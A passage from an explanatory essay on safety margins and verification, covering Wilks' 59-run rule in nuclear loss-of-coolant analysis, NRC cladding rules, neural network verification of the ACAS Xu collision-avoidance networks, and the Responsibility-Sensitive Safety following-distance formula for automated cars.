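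The realistic calculation represents known effects more accurately, but the pessimistic one can also leave enough margin to cover some effects that engineers don't know about. Experiments in the early 1980s showed that fuel can crumble during an accident and settle in swollen parts of the cladding, where it concentrates heat. The NRC gave the problem a low priority because it judged that the pessimism in Appendix K more than offset the extra heat. That reasoning doesn't apply to a realistic calculation, which leaves out much of the pessimism. The NRC expected analysts using realistic models to include the crumbling explicitly.

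### Why 59 runs

In a realistic analysis, many inputs are uncertain, including the size of the break and the state of the plant when it happens. For each run of the simulation, the analyst draws a random value for each of these inputs and records the peak cladding temperature. She wants the *95th percentile*, the temperature that 95% of such runs would stay below, but each run can take a lot of computing time.

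The statistician Samuel Wilks published a solution in the 1940s. According to *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination* (2017), the German nuclear safety institute GRS introduced it to nuclear engineering in the early 1990s. It takes only a few steps to derive:

1. By definition, one run has a 95% chance of landing at or below the 95th percentile.
2. If the runs are independent, the chance that all N of them land there is 0.95^N.
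3. Otherwise at least one run lies above the percentile, and so the highest run does too. The chance of this is 1 − 0.95^N.
4. For N = 58 the chance is 0.949, and for N = 59 it is 0.952.

So 59 is the smallest number of runs whose highest result exceeds the 95th percentile with 95% confidence. If that result is below 2,200 °F, the analyst can claim with 95% confidence that at least 95% of the accidents she is simulating would stay within the limit. The 300 passing simulations of the bank account come from the same formula, because 0.99^300 is also about 0.05.

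The number of runs does not depend on how many inputs vary or how the results are distributed. Every run varies all the inputs together, which avoids the mistake of testing one change at a time. *Wilks' formula applied to computational tools*, a paper from Sandia National Laboratories, attributes the method's popularity to its simplicity and its fit with existing regulation.

An analyst who has to meet both the temperature and the oxidation limit needs more runs. The confidence is then the chance that at least two runs fall in the outer 5%, which is 1 − 0.95^N − N × 0.05 × 0.95^(N−1) for N runs (Shockling, 2015, *Non-Parametric Order Statistics*). This first reaches 95% at 93 runs.

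### What the 95% covers

The confidence figure accounts only for random sampling error. It is valid only if the runs are independent, the analyst has drawn them from the right distributions, and the computer code represents the reactor. Pál and Makai (2013), in *Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis*, note that engineers choose the input distributions by judgement. In Shockling's example, an analyst making a claim about accidents in January must use only temperatures that can occur in January. If the code makes every run 100 °F too cool, the highest of the 59 will also be 100 °F too cool, and the statistics will not reveal the error. Analysts therefore build some pessimism back into the code, and Shockling accepts that deciding whether the result satisfies the regulation remains partly subjective.

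Shockling, who worked for the reactor manufacturer Westinghouse, also tested the method on 2,725 simulated accidents from previous analyses. Their true 95th percentile was 1,771 °F. He drew random samples from them, repeating each type of analysis 10,000 times:

| Runs in each analysis | Result used | Average answer | Standard deviation of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | Highest | 1,921 °F | 101 °F |
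| 124 | Third highest | 1,859 °F | 62 °F |
| 181 | Fifth highest | 1,839 °F | 46 °F |

About 5% of the answers in each row were too low, as the formula predicts. But with 59 runs the average answer was 150 °F too high. Hallee and Metzroth (2017) found a similar excess in *Evaluation of Wilks’ One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*. Using 59 runs on a standard normal distribution, they got an estimate of 2.31, while the true value is 1.645.

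Pál and Makai object that the answer isn't repeatable. If an analyst does another 59 runs, the new highest result has an even chance of exceeding the old one. They show this with an artificial distribution whose true 95th percentile is about 28. The first set of 59 runs gave a maximum of about 45, and 1,000 further sets gave maxima from 22 to 132.

This variation is consistent with the formula, since about 940 of the 1,000 maxima in the same experiment exceeded the true percentile, close to the expected 952. But an analyst could abuse it by repeating the procedure five times and reporting only the lowest answer, which would exceed the percentile just 78% of the time. The procedure can also miss small dangerous regions. If 1% of possible accidents break the limit, a set of 59 runs will miss all of them 55% of the time.

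More runs reduce these problems. *Rank statistics and bootstrap*, a paper from the French nuclear safety institute, recommends several hundred runs, because computing has become much cheaper since the 1990s. Shockling argues that larger samples help both the regulator, because underestimates are less severe, and the operator, because larger samples avoid excessive estimates that would needlessly restrict the plant.

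### Dividing the margin by the uncertainty

The 59 runs show whether a percentile is below the limit. Engineers at the US nuclear weapons laboratories wanted a figure for how comfortably a design meets its requirements, because they had to certify warheads without test explosions. Their method, *quantification of margins and uncertainties*, divides one by the other:

ratio = (limit − predicted value) ÷ uncertainty.

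Suppose a simulation predicts a peak cladding temperature of 1,900 °F with an uncertainty of 150 °F. The margin below the 2,200 °F limit is 300 °F, so the ratio of margin to uncertainty is 300 ÷ 150 = 2. A ratio below 1 would mean that the uncertainty is larger than the margin.

The US National Research Council, which advises the government on science, reviewed the method in a 2009 report. It supported the general approach but criticised the laboratories for defining and calculating their uncertainties in different ways. It wanted them to distinguish more clearly between random variation and incomplete knowledge, and to document the expert judgement behind their figures.

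The definition of uncertainty makes an enormous difference. If the errors in the invented example follow a normal distribution, a ratio of 2 could mean any of the following:

| What the 150 °F represents | Margin in standard deviations | Chance of exceeding 2,200 °F |
|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation | 2 | 1 in 44 |
| The distance from the prediction to the 95th percentile | 3.3 | 1 in 2,000 |
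| Two standard deviations | 4 | 1 in 32,000 |

Random variation and incomplete knowledge also have different consequences. The location of a pipe break varies from one accident to the next, but the rate at which steam cools a given kind of cladding is fixed, though engineers may not know it exactly. If most of the 150 °F comes from uncertainty about that rate, an unfavorable value would make every accident hotter. More experiments could reduce this uncertainty, but not the variation in where pipes break.

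### Distance in standard deviations

Structural engineering has a more precise measure, which A. M. Hasofer and N. C. Lind proposed in 1974. Engineers express each uncertain quantity as a number of standard deviations from its mean. The *reliability index* is then the straight-line distance from the means to the nearest combination of values at which the structure fails.

To apply it to the reactor, suppose that the temperature at which the cladding fails is uncertain too. In another invented example, the peak temperature has a mean of 1,900 °F and a standard deviation of 80 °F, and the failure temperature has a mean of 2,200 °F and a standard deviation of 60 °F. Let u and v be the number of standard deviations by which each differs from its mean. The cladding fails when 1,900 + 80u is greater than 2,200 + 60v, or when 80u − 60v exceeds 300. This is a straight boundary, so the formula from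 the bank account gives the distance:

index = 300 ÷ √(80² + 60²) = 300 ÷ 100 = 3.

At the nearest failure, u = 2.4 and v = −1.8, so the peak temperature and the cladding's failure temperature are both 2,092 °F. For a change in only one of them to cause failure, the peak would have to rise by 3.75 standard deviations or the failure temperature would have to fall by five. The most likely failure therefore combines a moderately hot accident with moderately weak cladding, and an engineer who examined each uncertainty separately would miss it.

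If both quantities are normal and independent, and the boundary is straight, the index also gives the probability of crossing the boundary. Only movement directly towards the boundary matters. This movement follows a standard normal distribution and exceeds 3 with a probability of about 0.00135, or 1 in 740. Earlier indices could change if an engineer wrote the same failure condition differently, for example as a ratio of two temperatures instead of a difference. Hasofer and Lind solved this problem by measuring the distance to the boundary itself, which stays in the same place.

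The index covers only the nearest failure boundary. If a second boundary lay three standard deviations away in the opposite direction, the chance of failure would double to 0.0027, but the index would still be 3. The failure probability calculated from the index is also wrong if the boundary curves sharply or extreme values are more common than in a normal distribution. These errors matter most at high indices, where engineers rarely have enough data to check how often extreme values occur.

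### More power, less margin

Raising a reactor's power lets its operator sell more electricity, but the extra heat reduces the safety margin. In the earlier example, the predicted peak was 1,900 °F with an uncertainty of 150 °F. If each 1% of extra power raises that peak by 15 °F, a 5% increase takes the prediction to 1,975 °F, reduces the margin to 225 °F and lowers the ratio of margin to uncertainty from 2 to 1.5. A 10% increase lowers the ratio to 1. All three predictions are below the 2,200 °F limit, so a check of only whether the predicted peak meets the limit would not distinguish between them. Idaho National Laboratory's *Industry Application ECCS Cladding Acceptance Criteria* (2024) describes a method for managing margins that calculates how much each change in the inputs affects the temperature and oxidation results.

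Operators can sometimes raise a reactor's power by measuring it more accurately. Under Appendix K, a reactor licensed for 1,000 megawatts of heat needs an accident analysis at 1,020 megawatts to allow for a 2% error in measuring its power. If the operator installs a meter accurate to 0.4%, it can ask to run at almost 1,016 megawatts, because a 0.4% error would still leave the true power within the 1,020 already analysed, and the calculated peak temperature doesn't change. The NRC calls this a *measurement uncertainty recapture* uprate. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* reports that new NRC procedures put legal challenges to such uprates on the fastest hearing track.

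The NRC's July 2026 proposal would free up margin by changing which accidents need a pessimistic analysis. The current rule treats every pipe break alike, up to a complete break of the largest pipe. Under a new section, 50.46a, operators could choose to analyse the largest and least likely breaks with realistic assumptions. For those breaks, they would no longer have to assume that outside power and one piece of safety equipment fail at the same time. The dividing line between these and smaller breaks is based on breaks that experts expect about once in 100,000 years of reactor operation.

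The NRC expects some operators to use the change to increase power. They would still have to show that the reactor can survive the largest breaks, that any increase in overall risk is acceptably small, and that sufficient safety margins remain. But much of the new margin would come from assumptions about equipment and outside power, since a large break would release just as much water as before. Whether this is reasonable depends on how well the experts estimated the frequency of large breaks, because there is too little history to measure it directly.

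### A limit that new evidence moved

The margins discussed so far are distances to the 2,200 °F limit, but later research raised doubts about whether staying within the existing limits is enough. During normal operation, cladding slowly corrodes in water and absorbs some of the hydrogen released. An NRC research programme that began in 1997 found that oxygen makes hot cladding brittle faster when the cladding contains this hydrogen. Cladding that has spent years in a reactor may therefore become brittle even if an accident stays within the limits of 2,200 °F and 17% oxidation.

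Suppose new tests in the invented example show that the average failure temperature of old cladding is 2,100 °F instead of 2,200 °F. The reliability index falls from 3 to 2, and the probability of failure rises from 1 in 740 to 1 in 44, even though the reactor, its power and the simulated accidents are the same.

The NRC has tried to update the rule for many years. Its researchers recommended a revision in 2008, and the agency published a proposal, *Performance-Based Emergency Core Cooling Systems Cladding Acceptance Criteria* (2014). McCree sent the commissioners a final version, *Draft Final Rule* (2016), on behalf of the NRC's staff. The commissioners returned it in April 2024 and told the staff to reconsider the findings with more attention to risk. They also asked whether a temperature limit belonged in the regulations or only in guidance.

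Under the July 2026 proposal, operators who chose the new section 50.46a would have to account for embrittlement in their analyses. For them, 2,200 °F would appear only in guidance, as an upper limit that might have to be lower for some cladding. Operators who stayed with section 50.46 would keep the present limits. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that the NRC's chairman expected the commissioners to review a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

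The NRC maintains that today's reactors are safe. Its *Licensing Safety Analysis for Loss-of-Coolant Accidents* (2025) explains that NRC staff assessed each plant in the fleet in 2011 and have updated the assessment every year since. The NRC attributes adequate protection to the present limits together with these assessments, so a reviewer who relied on section 50.46 alone would miss part of the evidence.

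### Where the margin sits in a safety case

In a safety case, the author states a main claim, divides it into smaller claims, and supports each with evidence. US reactor operators submit their evidence in a safety analysis report, but the argument can have the same structure. Here the main claim is that the core would remain coolable after a loss-of-coolant accident at the licensed power.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | What could undermine it |
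|---|---|---|
| Cladding within the limits keeps the fuel in a coolable shape | Laboratory tests on cladding | The hydrogen findings |
| Simulated accidents stay within the limits | The margin, its uncertainty and the 59 runs | Input distributions that are too narrow |
| The simulation represents the reactor | Comparisons with experiments | A physical effect missing from the code |
| The reactor runs as the analysis assumes | Power measurements and inspections | A faulty meter or an unrecorded change |

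The margin is part of the second claim, and it can't make up for every weakness in the others. If the code's predicted temperature might be 50 °F too low, a margin of 300 °F can cover the error, because both are in the same unit. But a wide margin below 2,200 °F is much less useful if that temperature is the wrong limit. AI developers who argue that a model falls below a danger threshold also need evidence for both the threshold and the margin.

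Ralph Meyer raised this kind of objection in a 2022 petition to the NRC. The temperature and oxidation limits help prevent brittle cladding from shattering, but hot cladding can also swell and burst while it is still ductile. Heavily used fuel may then escape through the opening as fine fragments. Meyer wanted the NRC to replace both limits with a cap on the share of fuel rods that burst, set at 1% for small pipe breaks and 10% for large ones.

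The NRC denied the petition in July 2025 because it preferred a risk-based approach and found too little evidence for Meyer's percentages. It agreed that existing accident analyses do not account for escaping fuel. Its studies predict that, at the fuel use it currently permits, 1% to 3% of the fuel might escape after a large break, which it considers a limited amount. It also accepted that using fuel for longer could make the core harder to cool. An operator who wants to do so would therefore need a separate claim about escaping fuel, with its own limit and evidence.

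## Aircraft collision avoidance: proving how far an advisory holds

A collision-avoidance system chooses among a few instructions, called *advisories*, whereas a reactor analysis produces a temperature that engineers can compare with a limit. A small change in the system's sensor readings can change which advisory it chooses. The approved action here is one advisory together with the readings that produced it.

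ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, part of the ACAS X family, which is meant to improve on the equipment that large airliners must carry today. Its developers computed the best advisory for a huge number of situations in advance and stored the results in a table. The table is more than 2 gigabytes, which may be too large for certified aircraft hardware, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce it in less than 3 megabytes. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) tested an early prototype of these networks.

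The system uses seven pieces of information about an encounter with another aircraft, the *intruder*:

- the distance to the intruder
- the direction of the intruder, relative to the aircraft's own heading
- the intruder's heading, also relative to the aircraft's own
- the speeds of both aircraft (two inputs)
- the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation
- the previous advisory

The last two items determine which network the system uses. There are five possible previous advisories and nine time settings, which gives 45 combinations. The chosen network takes the other five items as inputs and calculates a score for each advisory: clear of conflict (no turn needed), a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees per second, or a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees per second. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

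The rule boundary is therefore wherever two advisories tie for the lowest score. The harm boundary is a *near mid-air collision*, which usually means two aircraft are within both separation limits from the earlier aircraft example (500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically) at the same time. Earlier certification work relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters, but the networks accept any value within a continuous range, so they could still give a wrong advisory for values between the simulated cases.

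### The margin between two scores

Suppose a network gives clear of conflict a score of 0.20, weak left 0.50, and every other advisory more than 0.50. The *score margin* is the difference between the two best (lowest) scores, here 0.30. It is in units of score, so we need to convert it into a distance in the inputs.

Let L be the most that any score can change when the inputs change by one unit. If the inputs change by d, the clear-of-conflict score can rise by at most L × d, and the weak-left score can fall by at most L × d. The margin can therefore shrink by at most 2 × L × d. The other advisories start even further behind, so none of them can overtake sooner. The advisory is certain to stay the same as long as

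d < margin ÷ (2L).

If L is 3, the distance to a different advisory is at least 0.30 ÷ (2 × 3) = 0.05. The factor of 2 is there because one score can rise while the other falls.

Multiplying the limits for a network's layers usually gives far too large a value for L. Each ACAS Xu network applies seven sets of weights in sequence. If each set could at most double a change in its inputs, this method would give L = 2⁷ = 128, and the guaranteed distance would fall to 0.30 ÷ 256, or about 0.001. The true distance might be 50 times larger, because the layers rarely all amplify the same change by their maximum amount.

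### Turning a network into linear constraints

Katz and colleagues' algorithm, Reluplex, avoids this problem by analysing the network exactly. Each network contains 300 internal nodes. A node multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds the results, and then applies a function called a *ReLU*, which leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. The weighted sums are linear, so the methods that solve production plans can handle them. The ReLU as a whole isn't linear, but it is linear within each of these two cases.

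The obvious approach is to solve a separate linear problem for every combination of cases. With 300 nodes, that could mean 2³⁰⁰ problems, a number with 91 digits. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) identifies this growth as the main obstacle to verifying larger networks. Reluplex postpones the choice between cases for as long as it can, and *DeepSafe* (2017) notes that it can often ignore many of the ReLUs entirely. It works as follows:

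1. The user describes a violation, such as a region of inputs in which a forbidden advisory has the lowest score. Any solution is a counterexample.
2. Reluplex represents each node by two variables, one for the incoming sum and one for the outgoing value. Linear equations connect the nodes.
3. It starts with values that satisfy the equations and corrects any that are outside their permitted range. This is the *simplex method*, a standard algorithm for linear programmes.
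4. It then looks for nodes whose outgoing value doesn't match their incoming sum and corrects those too. A correction can disturb other values, so it repeats steps 3 and 4.
5. If it has had to correct the same node five times, it splits the problem in two. In one part the node's sum can't be negative, and in the other it can't be positive.
6. If every part ends in a contradiction, there is no counterexample and the property holds.

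Katz and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network whose input x lies between 0 and 1. One node receives x, another receives −x, and the output is the sum of their outgoing values. Reluplex has to determine whether the output can be between 0.5 and 1. It starts with every value at 0 and raises the output to 0.5. To satisfy the output equation, it also raises the first node's outgoing value to 0.5. That node's incoming value is still 0, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5, which makes x equal to 0.5. The second node now receives −0.5, and its outgoing value of 0 is already correct. Reluplex has found a solution without splitting the problem.

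Suppose that x can't exceed 0.4. Since x is never negative, the first node always passes it on unchanged and the second always returns 0. The output therefore equals x and can't reach 0.5, so there is no solution. Reluplex computes such limits throughout its search. On the ACAS Xu networks, after it had split about 10% of the nodes, the limits often determined whether each remaining node passed on its input or returned 0.

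Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex and five existing solvers on eight simple questions about the networks, with a limit of four hours per question. Reluplex solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on any of them, while the best of the other solvers solved three. Researchers are still extending the method. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), for example, extends it to the convolutional networks common in image recognition.

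### What Reluplex proved and refuted

Katz and colleagues then tested ten properties that matter for safety or for avoiding needless turns:

| Property | Networks tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the clear-of-conflict score stays below a fixed threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer in time for 4 |
| In similar conditions, clear of conflict is never the worst-scoring advisory | 36 | Proved for 1, refuted for 35 |
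| If the intruder is directly ahead, the advisory is never clear of conflict (two versions) | 42 for each version | Proved for all |
| The advisories are consistent within a particular region (six properties) | 1 for each property | 4 proved, 1 refuted, 1 no answer in time |

The 35 refutations turned out to be acceptable. The networks strongly tend to repeat the previous advisory, so after advising a turn, they may keep advising one even when the intruder is far away. The property was too strict, and the networks didn't need fixing. A counterexample shows that a network violates a written property, but someone still has to work out whether the network or the property is wrong.

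Refuting the consistency property revealed a fault in the network. If the vertical separation is large and the previous advisory was weak left, the network should output either weak left or clear of conflict. Reluplex found an input for which the network gave neither advisory and disagreed with the original table. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

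### How far five advisories hold

The ten properties cover whole regions of inputs. To measure the distance for individual advisories, Katz and colleagues chose five arbitrary input points for one network. For each point, they checked whether the advisory could change if every input moved by up to a given amount. This test uses the largest-single-change measure from the bank account example. They tried five amounts from 0.01 to 0.1.

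| Point | Largest amount for which the advisory provably stays the same | Smallest amount for which it can change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.1 | Above 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.1 | Above 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.025 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.1 | Above 0.1 |

For points 1 and 4, the distance lies between 0.025 and 0.05, and trying amounts in between would narrow the range. Larger regions are harder to check. At point 5, the proof for 0.01 took six seconds, while the proof for 0.1 took just over four hours.

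An engineer has to convert these figures into physical units to compare them with the accuracy of the aircraft's sensors. Suppose each input is scaled so that its full range has length 1, and the range of distances is 60,000 feet. An amount of 0.025 would then allow an error of 1,500 feet in the distance and 9 degrees in each angle, together with errors in both speeds. The proof doesn't cover sensor errors larger than these.

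Results at five points in one network are weak evidence about the rest. Katz and colleagues also tried to prove a limit, valid near every input, on how much the scores can change. This requires comparing two copies of the network, which doubles the number of nodes, and searching the whole input range. They succeeded only with small networks.

### Verification in 2025 and 2026

Verification has become much faster since 2017, when Reluplex took an average of 2.7 hours per network to prove the first ACAS Xu property. VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verification tools that began in 2020, gives every team the same problems and hardware of equal cost. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports results for 186 ACAS Xu problems: the first four properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each. Three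 tools solved all 186 within the limit of 116 seconds per problem, proving the property in 139 cases and finding a counterexample in 47.

The most successful tools calculate upper and lower limits for the nodes, layer by layer, usually on graphics processors. If the limits are too loose to settle the question, the tool divides the problem into smaller parts and calculates tighter limits for each. One such tool, α,β-CROWN, came first in 2025, and Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, in *Clip-and-Verify*, state that it had also won every year since 2021. Its results in 2025 show what exact verification can now manage:

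| Problem set | Parameters in each network | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 125 of 200 |
| Image recognition with 100 categories | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 129 of 200 |
| Image recognition with 200 categories | 3.6 million | 175 of 200 |
| VGGNet-16, a large image network | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

Size is not the only thing that makes a network hard to verify. α,β-CROWN solved every problem for the largest network, but some of these allowed only a single pixel to change. The transformers are tiny, but they contain more complicated operations than ReLUs. The transformer set also leaves out the easiest problems, so the tool would succeed on a larger share of ordinary images than the 125 of 200 it solved here.

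The 2026 competition took place alongside a conference in Lisbon in July, according to Wooding (2026), in *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) lists many transformer problems for which only one tool reported a proof, in about one second, while the others gave no answer. These proofs could be a real advance, but no other tool's result is available to confirm them.

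### When "safe" is the wrong answer

Verification tools sometimes report that a network is safe when it isn't. One set of problems in the 2025 competition had 50 pairs of networks and regions, each with a deliberately hidden counterexample, so none was safe. The tools NeuralSAT and CORA reported 12 and 18 of them as safe, respectively. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples, although its own team had designed the test. The competition organisers would like every tool to eventually produce a proof that a separate program can check.

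Rounding makes such errors harder to judge. Computers store most numbers only approximately, and different processors can round the same calculation differently. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that broke a property on one machine but not on another, so they scored the competition both strictly and with a tolerance of one millionth. The strict scoring accepted the 12 false proofs from NeuralSAT and the 18 from CORA, and each tool's count of wrong answers rose by exactly that number when the tolerance was applied.

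Reluplex has a similar weakness. Exact arithmetic would have been at least ten times slower, so Katz and colleagues used rounded numbers, checked the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and corrected it if it exceeded one millionth. They acknowledge that these checks increase confidence in the results but do not guarantee that they are correct. An engineer can guard against rounding by requiring a small score margin that is larger than any possible rounding error, instead of accepting a tie.

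Tools that rely on search can make much larger mistakes. SobolBox, another competitor, samples a network's inputs, refines the most promising samples, and may report the network as safe if it finds no violation. Its developer describes such answers as high-confidence but not guaranteed. In a set of 1,080 problems about classifying sentences, SobolBox received credit for 795 safe answers under the strict scoring. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 647 of the 1,080, so the two tools must have disagreed on at least 362.

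Failed searches also misled early researchers studying adversarial examples, which are slightly altered inputs that make a network give a wrong answer. Between about 2014 and 2018, researchers often measured a network's robustness by attacking it and recording the smallest change that worked. Most attacks followed the *gradient*, the direction in which the network's scores change fastest. Some defences made the gradient useless near the original input without moving the nearest wrong answer further away. The attacks then failed or found only distant examples, so researchers reported too large a distance. In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine recent defences and found this problem in seven. With better attacks, they defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly.

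### Certifying a network by adding noise

For networks too large to verify exactly, *randomised smoothing* offers a different kind of proof. It replaces the original network with a vote. The user adds random noise to the input many times, runs the network on each noisy copy, and takes the most common answer. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the winning answer has a probability of at least p, the vote cannot change within a straight-line distance of

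certified radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a normally distributed value falls with probability p. For p = 0.99 it is 2.33, so with σ = 0.5 the certified radius is 0.5 × 2.33 = 1.16.

Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved this formula in 2019. In the worst case, all the noisy inputs that give the winning answer lie on one side of a straight boundary, and the input moves directly towards it. For the winning answer to have probability p, the boundary must start σ × Φ⁻¹(p) away from the input. When the input reaches the boundary, the winning answer has a probability of exactly one half. In any other arrangement, the input could move at least as far before the winning answer lost the vote.

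The user has to estimate p from samples. If the network gives the same answer for all of 1,000 noisy copies, the reasoning behind the 59 reactor runs gives 99.9% confidence that p is at least 0.993, for a radius of 1.23. With 100,000 copies and the same agreement, the radius rises only to about 1.9. Large certified radii therefore need either a lot of computation or more noise, and more noise makes it harder for the network to recognise the input.

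A radius of 1.16 also allows only a small change to each value when the change is spread across a whole image. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so if all of them change by the same amount, each can change by only 0.021, or about 5 steps on the usual scale of 255. The guarantee applies only to the vote, not to the original network deployed without the noise. For ACAS Xu, exact verification is more suitable because the networks are small, and deliberately adding noise to another aircraft's position would be hard to justify.

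### A stable advisory can still end in a collision

All the proofs so far concern the advisory at a single moment. A real encounter involves a series of advisories, each of which changes the aircraft's path and therefore the readings used to choose the next. To address this, Katz and colleagues suggested combining their method with earlier work on the ACAS X table to verify that following the networks' advisories avoids collisions.

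*Policy Validation*, a textbook chapter, contains a simplified collision-avoidance problem that shows why a correct and stable advisory may not be enough. An intruder approaches head-on, and our aircraft can only climb or descend. A collision occurs if the aircraft pass within 50 metres of each other. Suppose both are flying level at the same height, and ours can accelerate upwards by at most 1 metre per second squared. In t seconds it can climb at most t²/2 metres, so it needs at least 10 seconds to gain 50 metres. With 8 seconds left, it can gain only 32 metres. The aircraft will collide even if "climb" is the best advisory for every similar set of readings and a verifier proves that the advisory stays the same throughout that region.

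The distance to a different advisory and the distance to a collision can move in opposite directions. As the intruder gets closer, one advisory may become more clearly the best, so its score margin grows while the time left to act decreases.

ACAS Xu uses the previous advisory to select one of its 45 networks, so a small error in one reading can change the current advisory and, in turn, which network processes the next readings. A robustness proof for one network assumes a fixed previous advisory, so it also doesn't cover this effect.

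Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran examined whole sequences of advisories in 2022. They divided the possible encounters into small cells and worked backwards from collisions to see whether any safe starting position could lead to one. They assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that followed every advisory immediately, and an intruder that flew in a straight line, all of which favoured the system. Where they couldn't prove safety, they used smaller cells, and they eventually found encounters in which the original networks allowed a collision even under these assumptions. Years of proofs about single advisories had not ruled out such collisions. The networks were an early prototype, so the result doesn't apply to equipment in service.

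### Searching for the most likely collision

Proving that every encounter ends safely is often impossible, because in some encounters no advisory can prevent a collision. Engineers then want to know how often collisions happen and what the likely ones look like.

Ordinary simulation estimates collision risk poorly because collisions are rare. In the simplified problem in *Policy Validation*, 10,000 simulations of a well-designed system produced three collisions. The estimated probability is therefore 0.0003, but the usual 95% confidence interval runs from slightly below zero, which is impossible, to 0.00064. *Importance sampling* improves the estimate by simulating dangerous starting positions more often than they occur and giving each of them less weight in the result. In a harder version of the problem, which began only 20 seconds before the potential collision, this method produced 939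 collisions, compared with 246 from ordinary sampling.

*Adaptive stress testing* searches for the most likely sequence of events that ends in a near mid-air collision. At every step of a simulation, an algorithm chooses what happens next, such as a turn by the intruder or a slow response by a pilot. The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps. The algorithm scores each step by the logarithm of its probability and adds up the scores, which ranks sequences in the same order. If the simulation ends without a near collision, the algorithm deducts a penalty that grows with the distance by which the aircraft missed each other. It uses these scores to learn which choices to try next.

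Suppose one route to a near collision requires a sensor failure with a probability of 1 in 1,000, and another requires three slightly slow responses in a row, each with a probability of 1 in 5. The second route has a probability of 1 in 125, so it is eight times as likely, and adaptive stress testing would select it. A tester looking for the fewest changes would choose the sensor failure. When all the disturbances are independent and normally distributed, the most likely failure is also the nearest one in standard deviations, as it was for the reactor cladding.

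Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced the method in 2015 and tested it on a prototype of ACAS X that issues climb and descend advisories. They simulated encounters with one intruder and with several. The method found more near collisions than random simulation did, and those it found were more likely to happen in reality. In later work, Lee and colleagues ran ACAS X and the existing airliner system side by side and searched for encounters in which only ACAS X failed. Both systems will fail in some encounters, so this comparison helps a regulator decide whether to replace the old one.

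The probability of the sequence depends on the simulator's assumptions about pilots and aircraft. If pilots respond slowly more often than the simulator assumes, the most likely failure may actually be a different one. The physical model matters too. In *Policy Validation*, a system designed for an aircraft that can accelerate at 1 metre per second squared performed poorly in some situations when the actual limit was 0.25. At that limit, the aircraft in the earlier example would need at least 20 seconds, rather than 10, to gain 50 metres.

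The search can also miss a collision that is more likely than the one it reports. But each collision it finds comes with a complete sequence of events, which engineers can replay to see where an earlier or different advisory would have helped. They may decide not to design for sequences that are too unrealistic, such as one in which both aircraft climb faster than any real aircraft can.

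## Automated driving: searching for the point where a manoeuvre becomes unsafe

Keeping a safe distance from the car ahead is simpler than avoiding another aircraft, because the danger depends mostly on one number, the gap between the cars. Suppose an automated car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), 50 metres behind another car at the same speed. Its software decides that the gap is safe and lets the car keep going. This decision is the approved action, and it relies on assumptions about how quickly the automated car can respond and how hard each car can brake.

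### The gap a car needs

A widely discussed formula for this gap comes from Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance systems. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, propose a set of rules called *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS), which turns the legal duty to take reasonable care into mathematics. The rule for following another car allows for an unlucky moment. The front car brakes hard just as the rear car is accelerating, and the rear car takes a short time to respond and then brakes only moderately. The required gap is

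v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² ÷ 2b − v_f² ÷ 2B,

or zero if this is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, and a is the most the rear car might accelerate during that time. The rear car then brakes at b or more, and the front car brakes at B or less. Suppose ρ is 0.5 seconds, a is 2 m/s², b is 4 m/s² and B is 8 m/s².

| Term | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
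| v_r ρ | Distance the rear car covers at its current speed before it responds | 10 m |
| ½aρ² | Extra distance if it is accelerating | 0.25 m |
| (v_r + aρ)² ÷ 2b | Its braking distance from the higher speed of 21 m/s | 55.1 m |
| v_f² ÷ 2B | The front car's braking distance, which the formula subtracts | 25 m |

The required gap is 40.4 metres, so the car has 9.6 metres to spare. An early version of the paper counted the second term twice, which would have added 0.25 metres here. Braun (2018), in *Minimum safe distance*, credits the engineer Thusitha Parakrama with finding the mistake.

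Mobileye's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* page compares the formula with the two-second rule that human drivers learn. At 20 m/s, two seconds is 40 metres, almost exactly the gap the formula gives. But braking distance grows with the square of speed, so when both cars travel at 30 m/s, the two-second rule gives 60 metres and the formula gives 79.

When the gap is shorter than the required length, the rear car must brake until the gap is long enough again or the car has stopped, but the two cars won't necessarily collide. The formula therefore gives a rule boundary, and the harm boundary usually lies some way beyond it. For example, if the front car brakes at 5 m/s² instead of 8, a gap of only 25.4 metres is enough for the rear car to avoid hitting it.

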